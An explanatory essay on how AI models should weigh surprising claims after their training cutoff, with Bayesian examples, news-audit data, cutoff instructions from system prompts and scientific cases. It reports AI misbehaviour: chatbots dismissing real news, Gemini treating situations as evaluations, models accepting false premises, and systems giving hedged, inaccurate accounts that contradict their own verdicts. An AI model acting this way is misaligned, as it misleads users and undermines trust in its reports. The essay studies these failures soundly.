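Nobody has established why Gemini made this mistake so readily. Blair suspects that Google trained it too heavily on evaluations, so it learned to expect them everywhere. The training text may also have contributed. Any document written before the cutoff but set after it has to be fiction, a forecast or a mistake, so a model could learn that a future date is a reliable sign of fiction. That rule works throughout training but starts to fail as soon as people use the model.

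### What the question should have told the model

Suppose a model's training data stops at the end of September 2024, and in early January 2026 a user asks it about the capture of Maduro by US forces. The numbers below are illustrative.

Based on what it knew at its cutoff, the model might give such a capture a 1 in 3,000 chance in any given month. If it assumes that only a month has passed, its prior is 0.03%, but 15 months have passed, which raises the prior to 0.5%. The monthly rate could also have changed since the cutoff, for example because of a military build-up that the model has never read about. A careful forecaster would raise the prior further to allow for that, but 0.5% is enough for this example.

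The user's question is also evidence. People occasionally ask about Maduro's capture even if it hasn't happened, because they are writing a thriller or have seen a rumour, but they ask far more often if it has. If the question is 100 times as common when the event is real, its likelihood ratio is 100, and the odds rise from 1:199 to 100:199, a probability of 33%. Replying "That didn't happen" would therefore be much too confident, even before the model has read any news reports.

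| What the model takes into account | Probability of the capture |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge, assuming one month has passed | 0.03% |
| Background knowledge, knowing that 15 months have passed | 0.5% |
| The 15 months and the question | 33% |
| The 15 months, the question and one pasted article | 72% |
| The 15 months, the question and three reports found by searching | 99.8% |

This also affects whether a model searches. A model that searches only when it is unsure would not search at a probability of 0.5%, but it clearly should at 33%. Failing to treat the question as evidence can therefore be enough to keep the model from finding out what happened.

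The ratio of 100 depends on why people ask. During a viral hoax, many people would ask about a capture that never took place. If that lowered the ratio to 5, the question would raise the probability only to 2.5%. A question is also better evidence for the general event than for its details, since people often misremember names and numbers.

Time makes some claims more likely, but not all. In 15 months a government can fall or a company can release a new model, but a perpetual motion machine remains as improbable as before.

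### One pasted article and several independent reports

The table gives a pasted article a likelihood ratio of only 5. A user who has invented the event, or is quoting from a novel, can easily supply an article about it. Further articles from the same user add little evidence, because someone willing to forge one could forge more. Karpathy supplied all the articles and images himself, so the model had some reason to treat them as one source.

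It mistakenly required strong evidence for a claim that was almost certain from the start. Nobody can use a model before its training data has been collected, so if a model's data runs through 2024, anyone using it is almost certainly doing so in 2025 or later. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists cutoffs and release dates for several models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all came out roughly eight to ten months after their cutoffs, and people keep using models long after release.

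Reports found by searching are stronger evidence because the user didn't choose them. Suppose three news organisations each do their own reporting, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 50. If their errors were completely independent, the combined ratio would be 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000. But they could all be wrong for the same reason, for instance if someone had tampered with the search results. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fabrication that would produce all three reports, the combined ratio is about 992:

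1 / (1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/125,000) ≈ 992

That still raises the probability from 33% to 99.8%. More reports would barely increase it, because almost all the remaining doubt is about a shared cause.

A model can read the same three reports and still disbelieve them if it starts from the wrong prior. If it assumes that just one month has passed and doesn't count the user's question as evidence, the reports raise its probability to only 25%. Its arithmetic would be correct, but the user would see a chatbot that doesn't believe the news.

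Outdated training data would also explain many surprises at once. If a model treats 2024 as the current year, a new president, a renamed department and unfamiliar AI models may look as suspicious as the celebrity encounters of McGrew's Henry, because a single hoax would explain them all. The passage of more than a year would explain them too, and it has a far higher prior probability than a hoax.

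The lottery example helps to explain a further weakness of the hoax hypothesis. A satirist inventing the news of 2026 could choose among many possible futures, so any particular set of names is improbable under that hypothesis too. In the Department of War example, the results that Gemini treated as suspect came from sources such as a regional broadcaster and the US Space Force's website, where satire seldom appears.

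A perfect simulation is harder to rule out. It would produce the same search results as the real world, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and reading more results can't help tell them apart. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the prior, and Gemini's seems to have been much too high. When Blair gave Gemini a casual coding task and asked for the probability that it was in an evaluation, its answers ranged from 10% to 65%.

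Even if a model is being tested, the news it is shown may be real. The main questions in the news audit by Suzgun and colleagues, for example, were about real events.

Forged pictures of a real event can also mislead a model into doubting the event. EBU Spotlight notes that the US government had released no official images of Maduro in custody when forged ones began to spread, and PolitiFact found signs of AI generation in pictures and clips of people supposedly celebrating in Venezuela. Forgers tend to choose subjects that people are already talking about, including real events, so a forged picture of the capture is almost no evidence against the capture. Even if Karpathy's thumbnails had been fake, as Gemini claimed, that would have been a poor reason to doubt the year.

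### How often disbelief causes errors

These anecdotes don't show how common each failure is. Suzgun and colleagues provide the best available figures. For 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC news services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day they used Gemini 3 Flash to turn the articles into 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per service. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots that could search the web, usually within a day of the articles' publication.

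Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have given it a slight advantage. Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%.

Search accounted for most of the difference in accuracy. On the questions from the US and Canada service, switching it off lowered the models' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. They still scored 51% to 61%, well above the 20% expected from guessing, because background knowledge can often narrow down the answer to a question about a new development.

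Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. The table combines the four least common categories.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant or not enough | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave an answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Misread the source, mixed up names or dates, or dropped a qualification | 11.1% |

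Retrieval problems caused 71.5% of the errors, and disbelief caused at most 8.2%. One typical retrieval error was on a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but models answered from English-language sources, which gave 10–12%.

The 8.2% amounts to 123 of 12,600 answers, or about 1%. These include mistaken inferences as well as refusals to believe the news. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the boundaries between categories are uncertain.

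Overriding the evidence caused 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 5.8% to 9.7% for the other models. That fits the stories about it treating recent news as suspect, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because it made few other errors. Its accuracy implies about 132 errors, of which about 28 were overrides. GPT-5 made about 315 errors, so a share of 5.8% to 9.7% means 18 to 31 overrides. The difference from Gemini 3 Flash is clearer, because the same calculation gives Flash only 5 to 9 overrides.

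When models found the right source, they almost always extracted the right answer. This agrees with Kawada and Kellis's finding that models trust tool output a great deal. That trust may also explain why Karpathy's model accepted a claim from a search after refusing to accept it from him.

However, the audit probably underestimates disbelief in startling news. Its prompts stated the date, and most of its questions concerned details such as a city or a figure. None of the five options in the main test allowed a model to deny that the event had happened, so a model that treated the story as fiction could still choose the right city. In a one-day comparison in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the chatbots had to write their own answers instead of choosing from the options.

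In another experiment, the researchers altered a fact in each question and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". One question attributed a figure to the Heritage Foundation that the article had credited to another organisation. GPT-5 accepted the false premises 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20% of the time. Across the four models tested, accuracy ranged from 19% to 70%.

This limits how much a model should infer from a question. The events in these questions were real, so a model would have been right to conclude that something of the kind had happened, but it also needed to check the details the user supplied. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro and GPT-5's answers to the altered questions are opposite errors, and looking up the event before judging the premise would help with both.

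### What developers tell their models

Developers can use the system prompt to tell a model how to handle its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps. In the 9 November version of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the company gives Claude a cutoff of the end of May 2026 and asks it to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone today. For matters such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and direct the user to web search. For later events, the instruction is that Claude "neither confirms nor denies post-May 2026 claims it can't verify without search".

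The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same rule, with a cutoff at the end of June. Anthropic explained in an earlier version, part of its *System Prompts*, that Claude can't verify such claims when search is off.

The rule would have prevented a flat denial of Maduro's capture, and it suits a claim that deserves a probability of around a third. It is less suitable for claims that don't become more plausible with time. Taken literally, it would also stop Claude from denying that someone built a perpetual motion machine in July.

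Anthropic has sometimes had to tell Claude about individual events in the system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. He explains that the model would otherwise deny this, because its training had ended too early and it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The model apparently treated a true claim about the 2024 election like the false claims about the 2020 one. Anthropic dropped the sentence for version 4.7, which had a training cutoff of January 2026.

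The Opus 5 prompt contains a newer notice of this kind. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic tells Claude that these events came after its training data ended, and that it shouldn't deny the suspension. Notices like this work for events that a developer can expect users to ask about, but a developer can't write one in advance for an overnight military raid.

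xAI takes a different approach with Grok. Suzgun and colleagues quote a prompt stating that Grok's knowledge is "continuously updated" and has "no strict knowledge cutoff", although they list a cutoff of November 2024 for Grok 4. The statement might discourage Grok from dismissing recent news, but it is true only of a system that searches. They caution that differences between prompts can't be shown to cause the differences in accuracy. OpenAI and Google don't publish the prompts for the products in the audit.

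A system prompt can also be missing. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation, but updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, which other developers use to build on Claude. Those developers have to write their own instructions, and if they leave out the date, the model has to infer it.

Anthropic says in its developer documentation that Claude decides when to search, and lists recent events and explicit requests among the reasons. The passages on the knowledge cutoff in its published prompts don't cover what to do when a search result seems unbelievable, though such guidance may exist elsewhere. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about an instruction missing from the published text. The model described additional blocks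 that Anthropic adds depending on which features are on, including one for web search. Anthropic hasn't published those blocks.

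## Unexpected scientific results

News organisations can confirm a real event within hours, but an unexpected scientific result may take years to confirm. Until then, scientists have to rely partly on how plausible the result is, and most implausible results turn out to be wrong.

### How many positive findings are true

John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist, calculated what share of a field's positive findings should be true in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). Let R be the prior odds, meaning the number of true hypotheses the field tests for every false one. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists, and the significance threshold is the probability that it reports an effect that doesn't exist. Then:

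share of positive findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + threshold)

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a positive finding is true equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the study's statistical power divided by its significance threshold. For a power of 0.8 and the usual threshold of 0.05, the ratio is 16. A positive finding is then 94% likely to be true if the prior odds were 1 to 1, but only 14% likely if they were 1 to 100.

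Ioannidis also allowed for bias, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. If bias turns 10% of would-be negative results into positive ones, true hypotheses give positive results 82% of the time and false ones 14.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 5.7.

| Prior odds | One study | One study with 10% bias | Two independent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 94% | 85% | 99.6% |
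| 1 to 10 | 62% | 36% | 96% |
| 1 to 100 | 14% | 5% | 72% |

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published psychology studies. Of the 97 that originally reported a significant effect, 36% did so again. More surprising original effects were less likely to replicate (correlation −0.24).

Lower priors would produce that correlation, but bias might too. Journals like surprising results, so researchers have more reason to keep analysing their data until they find one. If lower priors are the explanation, the surprising studies are as good as the others but start from worse odds, whereas with bias their evidence is weaker as well. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. It is also modest, so a reader who knew only that a result was surprising would have known fairly little about whether it would replicate. The original study's p-value,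 which is smaller when the evidence is stronger, predicted replication somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.33.

A field could repeat its unlikely positive results instead of dismissing them. Suppose it tests 100 true hypotheses and 10,000 false ones, and gets 80 true positives and 500 false ones, so that 14% of its positive results are true. Dismissing all 580 would lose 80 discoveries. Repeating those studies would add about 6% to the original work and leave 64 true findings and 25 false ones, which raises the share of true findings to 72%.

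Scientists have sometimes dismissed unexpected findings that they later accepted. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) gives the examples of continental drift and the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, both of which first met scepticism or outright rejection.

### Quasicrystals and faster-than-light neutrinos

In April 1982, the materials scientist Dan Shechtman fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry, meaning it looked the same when turned by 36 degrees. Sharp spots meant the atoms were ordered, and crystallographers believed that every ordered arrangement of atoms repeats at regular intervals, like wallpaper.

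A repeating pattern can't have tenfold symmetry. If rotating a flat lattice by an angle θ maps it onto itself, a matrix of whole numbers can represent the rotation, so 2 cos θ must be a whole number. This allows rotations by 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees. Tenfold symmetry would require a rotation by 36 degrees, for which 2 cos θ is about 1.62.

The most likely explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and imitate a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman looked for twins in his samples and found none. The head of his research group still asked him to leave, and he and three colleagues didn't publish the result until November 1984. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, defended a version of the twinning explanation until he died in 1994. By then, other laboratories had reproduced the pattern, and from 1987 they could grow samples large enough to examine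 with X-rays. Crystallographers changed their definition of a crystal to include those whose structure never repeats, and Shechtman won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The theorem about repeating patterns was correct, but the assumption that atoms can't be orderly unless their arrangement repeats was wrong. Decades of experience seemed to support that assumption, but much of that experience came from people who treated repetition as part of the definition of "crystal".

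In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, very light particles that hardly interact with matter, had travelled 730 km from CERN in Switzerland to a laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would. The claim had an extremely low prior probability because relativity had passed a century of tests, and in 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light years away had reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light, although they had much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos.

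Random variation would produce a discrepancy as large as OPERA's only about once in a billion experiments. But that figure doesn't account for equipment faults, which were the serious alternative explanation. If one timing experiment in 100 has a hidden fault that makes particles seem to arrive this early, the likelihood ratio in favor of faster-than-light neutrinos is at most 100, however many neutrinos the detector counts.

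The team repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got nearly the same answer. This ruled out a mistake about when each neutrino had set off, but not a fault in the clock, which both runs shared. In early 2012 the team found a badly connected optical fibre that had delayed a timing signal and made the neutrinos appear early. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, then timed neutrinos from the same beam, and their speed matched the speed of light within the margin of error.

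People were right to doubt both results at first, but someone who relied only on priors would have rejected both. Researchers could tell the results apart by testing a specific rival explanation for each. A search for crystal twins that could explain Shechtman's pattern found none, while OPERA's neutrinos no longer appeared to arrive early after the team fixed the fibre.

### Picking out the real abstract

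A language model's text probabilities contain some information about which scientific results to expect. In BrainBench, a test that Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published in 2024, models read two versions of an abstract from a recent neuroscience paper, the original and a copy in which only the result had been changed. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The models, which are now very old, chose the genuine abstract 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human neuroscientists.

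The two versions of the abstract share a subject and nearly all their wording, like the two sentences about the Eiffel Tower, so the difference in perplexity comes mostly from the difference in results. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the rest of the abstract to predict the result.

A score of 81% means that the genuine result is usually the more predictable one. But this average is a poor guide to the rare paper whose result contradicted the field's expectations. The altered version of that result may well match those expectations, and the perplexity rule would then wrongly pick it.

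Models are worse at predicting which of two new ideas will work. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of competing methods from AI papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked models which had done better on a set of benchmarks. At least one method in each pair was newer than the model's training data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, and other leading models of the time also did no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 older pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 77%. On a harder set of 45 pairs, the full system scored 64%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 49%.

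Background reading could make the predictions worse. In a trial on 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42% with no papers, 39% with the abstracts of related papers and 53% with summaries of the full texts. (Scores can be below 50% because Wen and colleagues marked a prediction wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas.) They found that abstracts biased the model towards older ideas. Established methods have a literature behind them that new ones lack, so a model that treats the number of favourable mentions as evidence of quality will underrate new methods.

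### Perplexity and influence

Zhang and Evans used perplexity to compare whole papers. They measured the perplexity of more than two million abstracts published just after the training cutoffs of five open models, so the models could not have memorised them. Papers on year-end lists of scientific breakthroughs had higher perplexity than average. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists had nominated as surprising also had higher perplexity than ones the panel considered unsurprising.

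In the natural and social sciences, papers with higher perplexity were more likely to appear in both the most and the least prestigious journals. For each unit of log perplexity, the odds of appearing in the most prestigious 5% of journals rose by a factor of at least 1.72, and the odds of appearing in the least prestigious 5% rose by a factor of at least 1.65. High perplexity was therefore a good sign that a paper would appear at one of these extremes, but it barely helped predict which one.

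Zhang and Evans argue that surprising papers eventually have more influence. They infer this from awards, prestigious journals and citations from a wider range of disciplines, because the papers were too recent to measure their eventual influence directly. Short-term citations rose with perplexity up to a point and then fell sharply. They take this to mean that surprising ideas need longer to be accepted, but it could also mean that many high-perplexity papers are less useful. Only later citations could show which explanation is right. In the arts and humanities, by contrast, the most predictable papers appeared in the best journals.

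Unusual prose can also raise perplexity. To check for this, Zhang and Evans replaced words in the abstracts with synonyms, and perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation. Word choice is therefore unlikely to explain the main results, though swapping synonyms doesn't change a paper's notation, sentence structure or how rarely people write about its subject.

BrainBench seems to reward low perplexity and Zhang and Evans seem to reward high perplexity, but the findings are compatible. Here are some invented perplexities for two papers:

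| | Genuine abstract | Abstract with altered result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional paper | 12 | 13 |
| Surprising paper | 20 | 22 |

In each row, the genuine abstract has a lower perplexity than the false one, as in BrainBench. The surprising paper's abstracts have higher perplexities than the conventional paper's, as in Zhang and Evans. Someone who turned the BrainBench rule into a cutoff and rejected every abstract with a perplexity above 15 would accept the false abstract of the conventional paper and reject the genuine abstract of the surprising one. A cutoff would also have counted against the new materials in Uzunoglu and colleagues' study.

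The papers had also passed a selection process that claims on the internet have not. Good journals usually publish a surprising result only if it has better evidence or matters more than an unsurprising one. Among papers in these journals, perplexity can therefore correlate with importance, even if most surprising claims are false. High perplexity is still not a reason to believe a claim, and a model that treated it as one would readily accept fringe physics.

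Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, try to separate ideas that don't make sense from ideas that nobody is likely to think of. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas and trained two scoring models. One estimates how well a set of ideas fits together in a single paper, and the other estimates how close the set is to what existing groups of researchers have worked on. A low score from the second model is no reason to doubt a proposal, since it only means that the proposal is far from those groups' work.

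One study used data from before 2025 to score about 3.4 million combinations of three ideas, then checked which appeared in papers from 2025. Among the top-scoring combinations, less than 1% of the total, the share that appeared was about 36 times what would be expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, favouring ideas far from existing groups raised the rate to 3.2 times chance. Even the first score is a kind of text probability, because it measures which ideas authors have tended to put in the same paper. It can be used to pick out promising questions, but it contains no information about their answers.

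### New questions that sound answered

A model may also misjudge a new result by making it sound old. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers that reviewers for a conference on language models had just accepted as new. The papers appeared after the models' training. He asked six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied each question. He first asked in an ordinary request, then as a yes-or-no question in a fresh session with the same search results.

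| System | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |

One question was whether a model can use a few of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open". When asked separately, it classified the question as unstudied and put the probability of an earlier study at 30%. The paper cited in its ordinary answer used different settings and much more of each user's history.

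Some of this hedging could be proper caution, since no search can prove that a study doesn't exist. But the systems also made specific, incorrect claims about papers. On the 40 questions, they said 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one main respect. A separate check by Astra, one of the systems under test, rejected 34 of those claims, and the other systems' own checks largely agreed. The systems themselves rejected 31 of the 34 when Zyskind asked them to compare the paper with the question. When someone had studied a question and the systems had the relevant paper, they said so plainly in 88% to 100% of answers.

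Closely related papers account for much of the hedging. Zyskind made open questions by altering published ones, then gave the models four papers, including the one the original question came from. When he replaced that paper with one that shared only the topic, hedging fell from 61% to 33%, while the yes-or-no judgments stayed almost the same.

The plausibility of the question also affected the answers. The test used 83 open questions, made by filling a fixed template with real scientific terms, that ranged from nonsense to plausible gaps in the literature. Ordinary answers implied some earlier study for 1% of the nonsensical questions, 7% of the far-fetched ones and 19% of the plausible ones. An increase with plausibility is reasonable as a prior, because people are more likely to have studied a sensible question. But the same models judged 98% to 100% of the questions unstudied, so their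 answers to the plausible ones implied earlier studies more often than their own judgments supported.

More capable models were more accurate in the yes-or-no judgments but also had larger gaps between judgment and answer. Capability correlated with the gap at 0.81 across 22 models that read the same papers. The failure is therefore in what the models report. Kawada and Kellis's models similarly adopted answers that they could reject when asked. Zyskind's remedy, building the reply from the model's own verdict and its separate checks of the papers, raised Astra's plain answers from 8% to 95%.

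A researcher who reads that a question is mostly answered might drop it or play down their contribution. Zyskind tested this only with other AI models in place of researchers. The models almost never advised dropping a project. However, they recommended explaining what was new in 84% of cases after a hedged answer and 23% after a plain one.

### AI reviewers and surprising results

Reviewers increasingly use language models to help write their reports, so a model that marked down surprising results could keep good papers out of journals. There is little direct evidence on this, and the closest results are about novelty.

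Zyskind gave the six systems research ideas from 2022 and 2023 conference submissions, which human reviewers had graded from 1 to 5 for novelty. In ordinary answers, the systems called 58% of the most novel ideas already studied, compared with 28% of the least novel. The systems may have remembered the submissions they were judging. Good ideas become well known, and the systems appeared to recognise 72% of the top-graded ideas but only 33% of the bottom-graded ones.

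When the systems gave grades instead of prose, they ranked a highly graded idea above a poorly graded one 68% of the time, whether or not they showed signs of recognising the ideas. None gave the top grade to any idea in the test set. Astra and Sonnet gave a middling 3 in 48 of 60 ratings of ideas that people had graded 1 or 2. The models therefore compressed the scale at both ends instead of penalising novelty in particular.

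Human reviewers don't seem to give surprising papers lower ratings on average, at least at AI conferences. In Zhang and Evans's sample of about 8,000 submissions, ratings rose very slightly with perplexity (a correlation of at least 0.03). Reviewers of high-perplexity papers used words like "perhaps" and "might" more often.

A proper test would change only a paper's result. In 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 human reviewers manuscripts with identical methods and different results. They rated the methods lower when the results went against their own theoretical views. Researchers could repeat the experiment with models by reversing the findings of unpublished papers and comparing the scores for method and for conclusion.

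A reviewer who gives a study's methods a slightly lower score because its result is unexpected is not necessarily biased. An unexpected result is some evidence of a fault in the study, as it was when OPERA measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, so the lower score can be reasonable. But the reviewer counts the prior twice if they lower the score because the result is improbable and then reject the conclusion because it is improbable and the methods are poor.

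### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, primes are spread about as evenly as they can be.

Few mathematicians would have been surprised to learn that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, but the claim that someone had proved it was improbable. Matthew Watkins's *proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis* lists dozens of attempts, including one titled "One page proof of Riemann Hypothesis". The Journal of Number Theory's *Common issues in proofs/disproofs of major conjectures* exists because authors keep making the same errors. An author's eminence does not guarantee that a proof is correct. Michael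 Atiyah, who had won the highest prizes in mathematics, presented a proof in 2018 that depended on a function with certain properties, and according to The Aperiodical, many people concluded that no such function can exist.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that new claims of a proof appear every year and almost all are wrong. Watkins repeats a joke that proving the hypothesis is easier than getting someone to read the proof. If the joke is fair, the low prior also kept mathematicians from reading the proofs, and so from collecting evidence.

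*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that just before the proof was announced, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035. When a user asked Claude about the chance of a proof in a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. This was overconfident even by the forecasters' standards, because their date implied a chance of about 0.7%, assuming a proof was as likely to come before 2035 as after and equally likely at any time before then. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not treating the question as evidence that the proof might already exist, the same mistake ChatGPT had made about Maduro.

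The prior also depends on which past cases a model compares the claim to. Announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis had a dismal record, but recent mathematics from leading AI companies had a good one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI had released in October and mentions only three retractions, all because of one sign error. Training data from before 2026 would include the failed proofs but none of these successes.

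Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. A computer checks every step of a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Writing such proofs used to take a great deal of human work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people roughly 20 years, whereas in 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

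The existence of Lean code is weak evidence by itself. The creator of at least one earlier Lean "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis later admitted that it was little more than a sketch. Xena points out that about 290 of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said that it did. A statement can also be subtly wrong. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean has also had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof, and AI systems are good at finding loopholes.

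The people who checked Alpöge's proof dealt with each of these possibilities. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after the announcement, on four grounds:

- The statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
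- The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

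In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports separate checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof added no unproved assumptions. Lean's checker and an independent one accepted the proof. On 26 November he confirmed a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted.

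These checks are not all independent. If Lean's main checker had a flaw, a hundred people running it would all get the same wrong answer, as OPERA did when it repeated its measurement with the same clock. The checkers that other people wrote add much more evidence, because each would need a different flaw for a false proof to pass them all.

A rough calculation shows how much this evidence can change a reader's estimate. The first column of probabilities below is for a reader who starts at 1 in 10,000, based on the record of announced proofs. The second is for a reader who also considers Alpöge's expertise and the recent successes of AI, and starts at 1 in 10. Suppose, pessimistically, that a false proof would pass Lean's main checker 1 time in 1,000 and all four sets of checks 1 time in 10 million. A correct formal proof always passes.

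| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1 in 10,000 | Starting at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | – | 0.01% | 10% |
| Lean's main checker accepts it | 1,000 | 9% | 99.1% |
| All four criteria met | 10,000,000 | 99.9% | Over 99.999% |

The two readers start far apart and end up practically agreeing, although neither changes their prior. The sceptic doesn't need to decide that the earlier failed attempts were better than they looked, and those failures are still a good reason to distrust the next proof that arrives as a PDF.

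People also don't have to understand the proof before accepting the theorem. Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true well before they could explain why. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. The proof's length and strange text weren't reasons to doubt it.

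An article's date still matters when a model looks the story up. On 20 November, the day of the announcement, The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) correctly reported that nobody had independently verified the claim. Searches may return that article for years, and a model that doesn't check the date could think the claim had failed verification when it had not yet been checked.

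## Training models to separate surprise from support

Sun and colleagues filter out destabilising evidence without changing the model, but better evidence helps only if the model weighs it properly. Developers can also try to train models to do this. The goal is for the model to follow Bayes' rule, counting the prior once and not shrinking the likelihood ratio just because the claim sounds odd.

Several training methods address part of the goal of teaching models to separate surprise from support. Comparing them requires a test that can distinguish a model that does this from one that is merely sceptical or trusting.

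### A test that varies plausibility, truth and evidence

Existing tests often let a model succeed for the wrong reason. A model that doubts every claim scores well on FACTors because most of the claims there are false, and a model that sticks to its own answers does well on ClashEval because most of the numerical documents there are wrong. A better test would include plausible claims and odd claims, with true and false examples of each, and would pair all four kinds with strong, weak and misleading evidence.

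Suppose a training set has 10,000 plausible claims, half of them true, and 10,000 odd claims, of which 1% are true. The model sees each claim twice, once with a report from a strong source that is right 99% of the time and once with a report from a weak source that is right 75% of the time. The likelihood ratios are 99 and 3. The table covers the reports that back a claim, and its last three columns show the probability a model would assign to the claim under different prior weights.

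| Claim | Source | True | False | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 (Bayes' rule) | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Strong | 4,950 | 50 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Plausible | Weak | 3,750 | 1,250 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Odd | Strong | 99 | 99 | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| Odd | Weak | 75 | 2,475 | 23% | 3% | 0.03% |

The strong source is wrong only 1% of the time, but false odd claims so outnumber true ones that half of its 198 reports in favour of odd claims are misleading. The model can't tell which ones, so it should give each of the 198 claims a probability of 50%.

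Researchers can't use the plausible claims here to measure the weight on the prior, because those claims have even prior odds. Their prior log-odds are therefore zero, and zero times any weight is zero. To measure the weight, a researcher has to vary the prior while keeping the evidence fixed, as Kawada and Kellis did.

A second number is needed for the evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use a formula from the economist David Grether that gives each part its own exponent:

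posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

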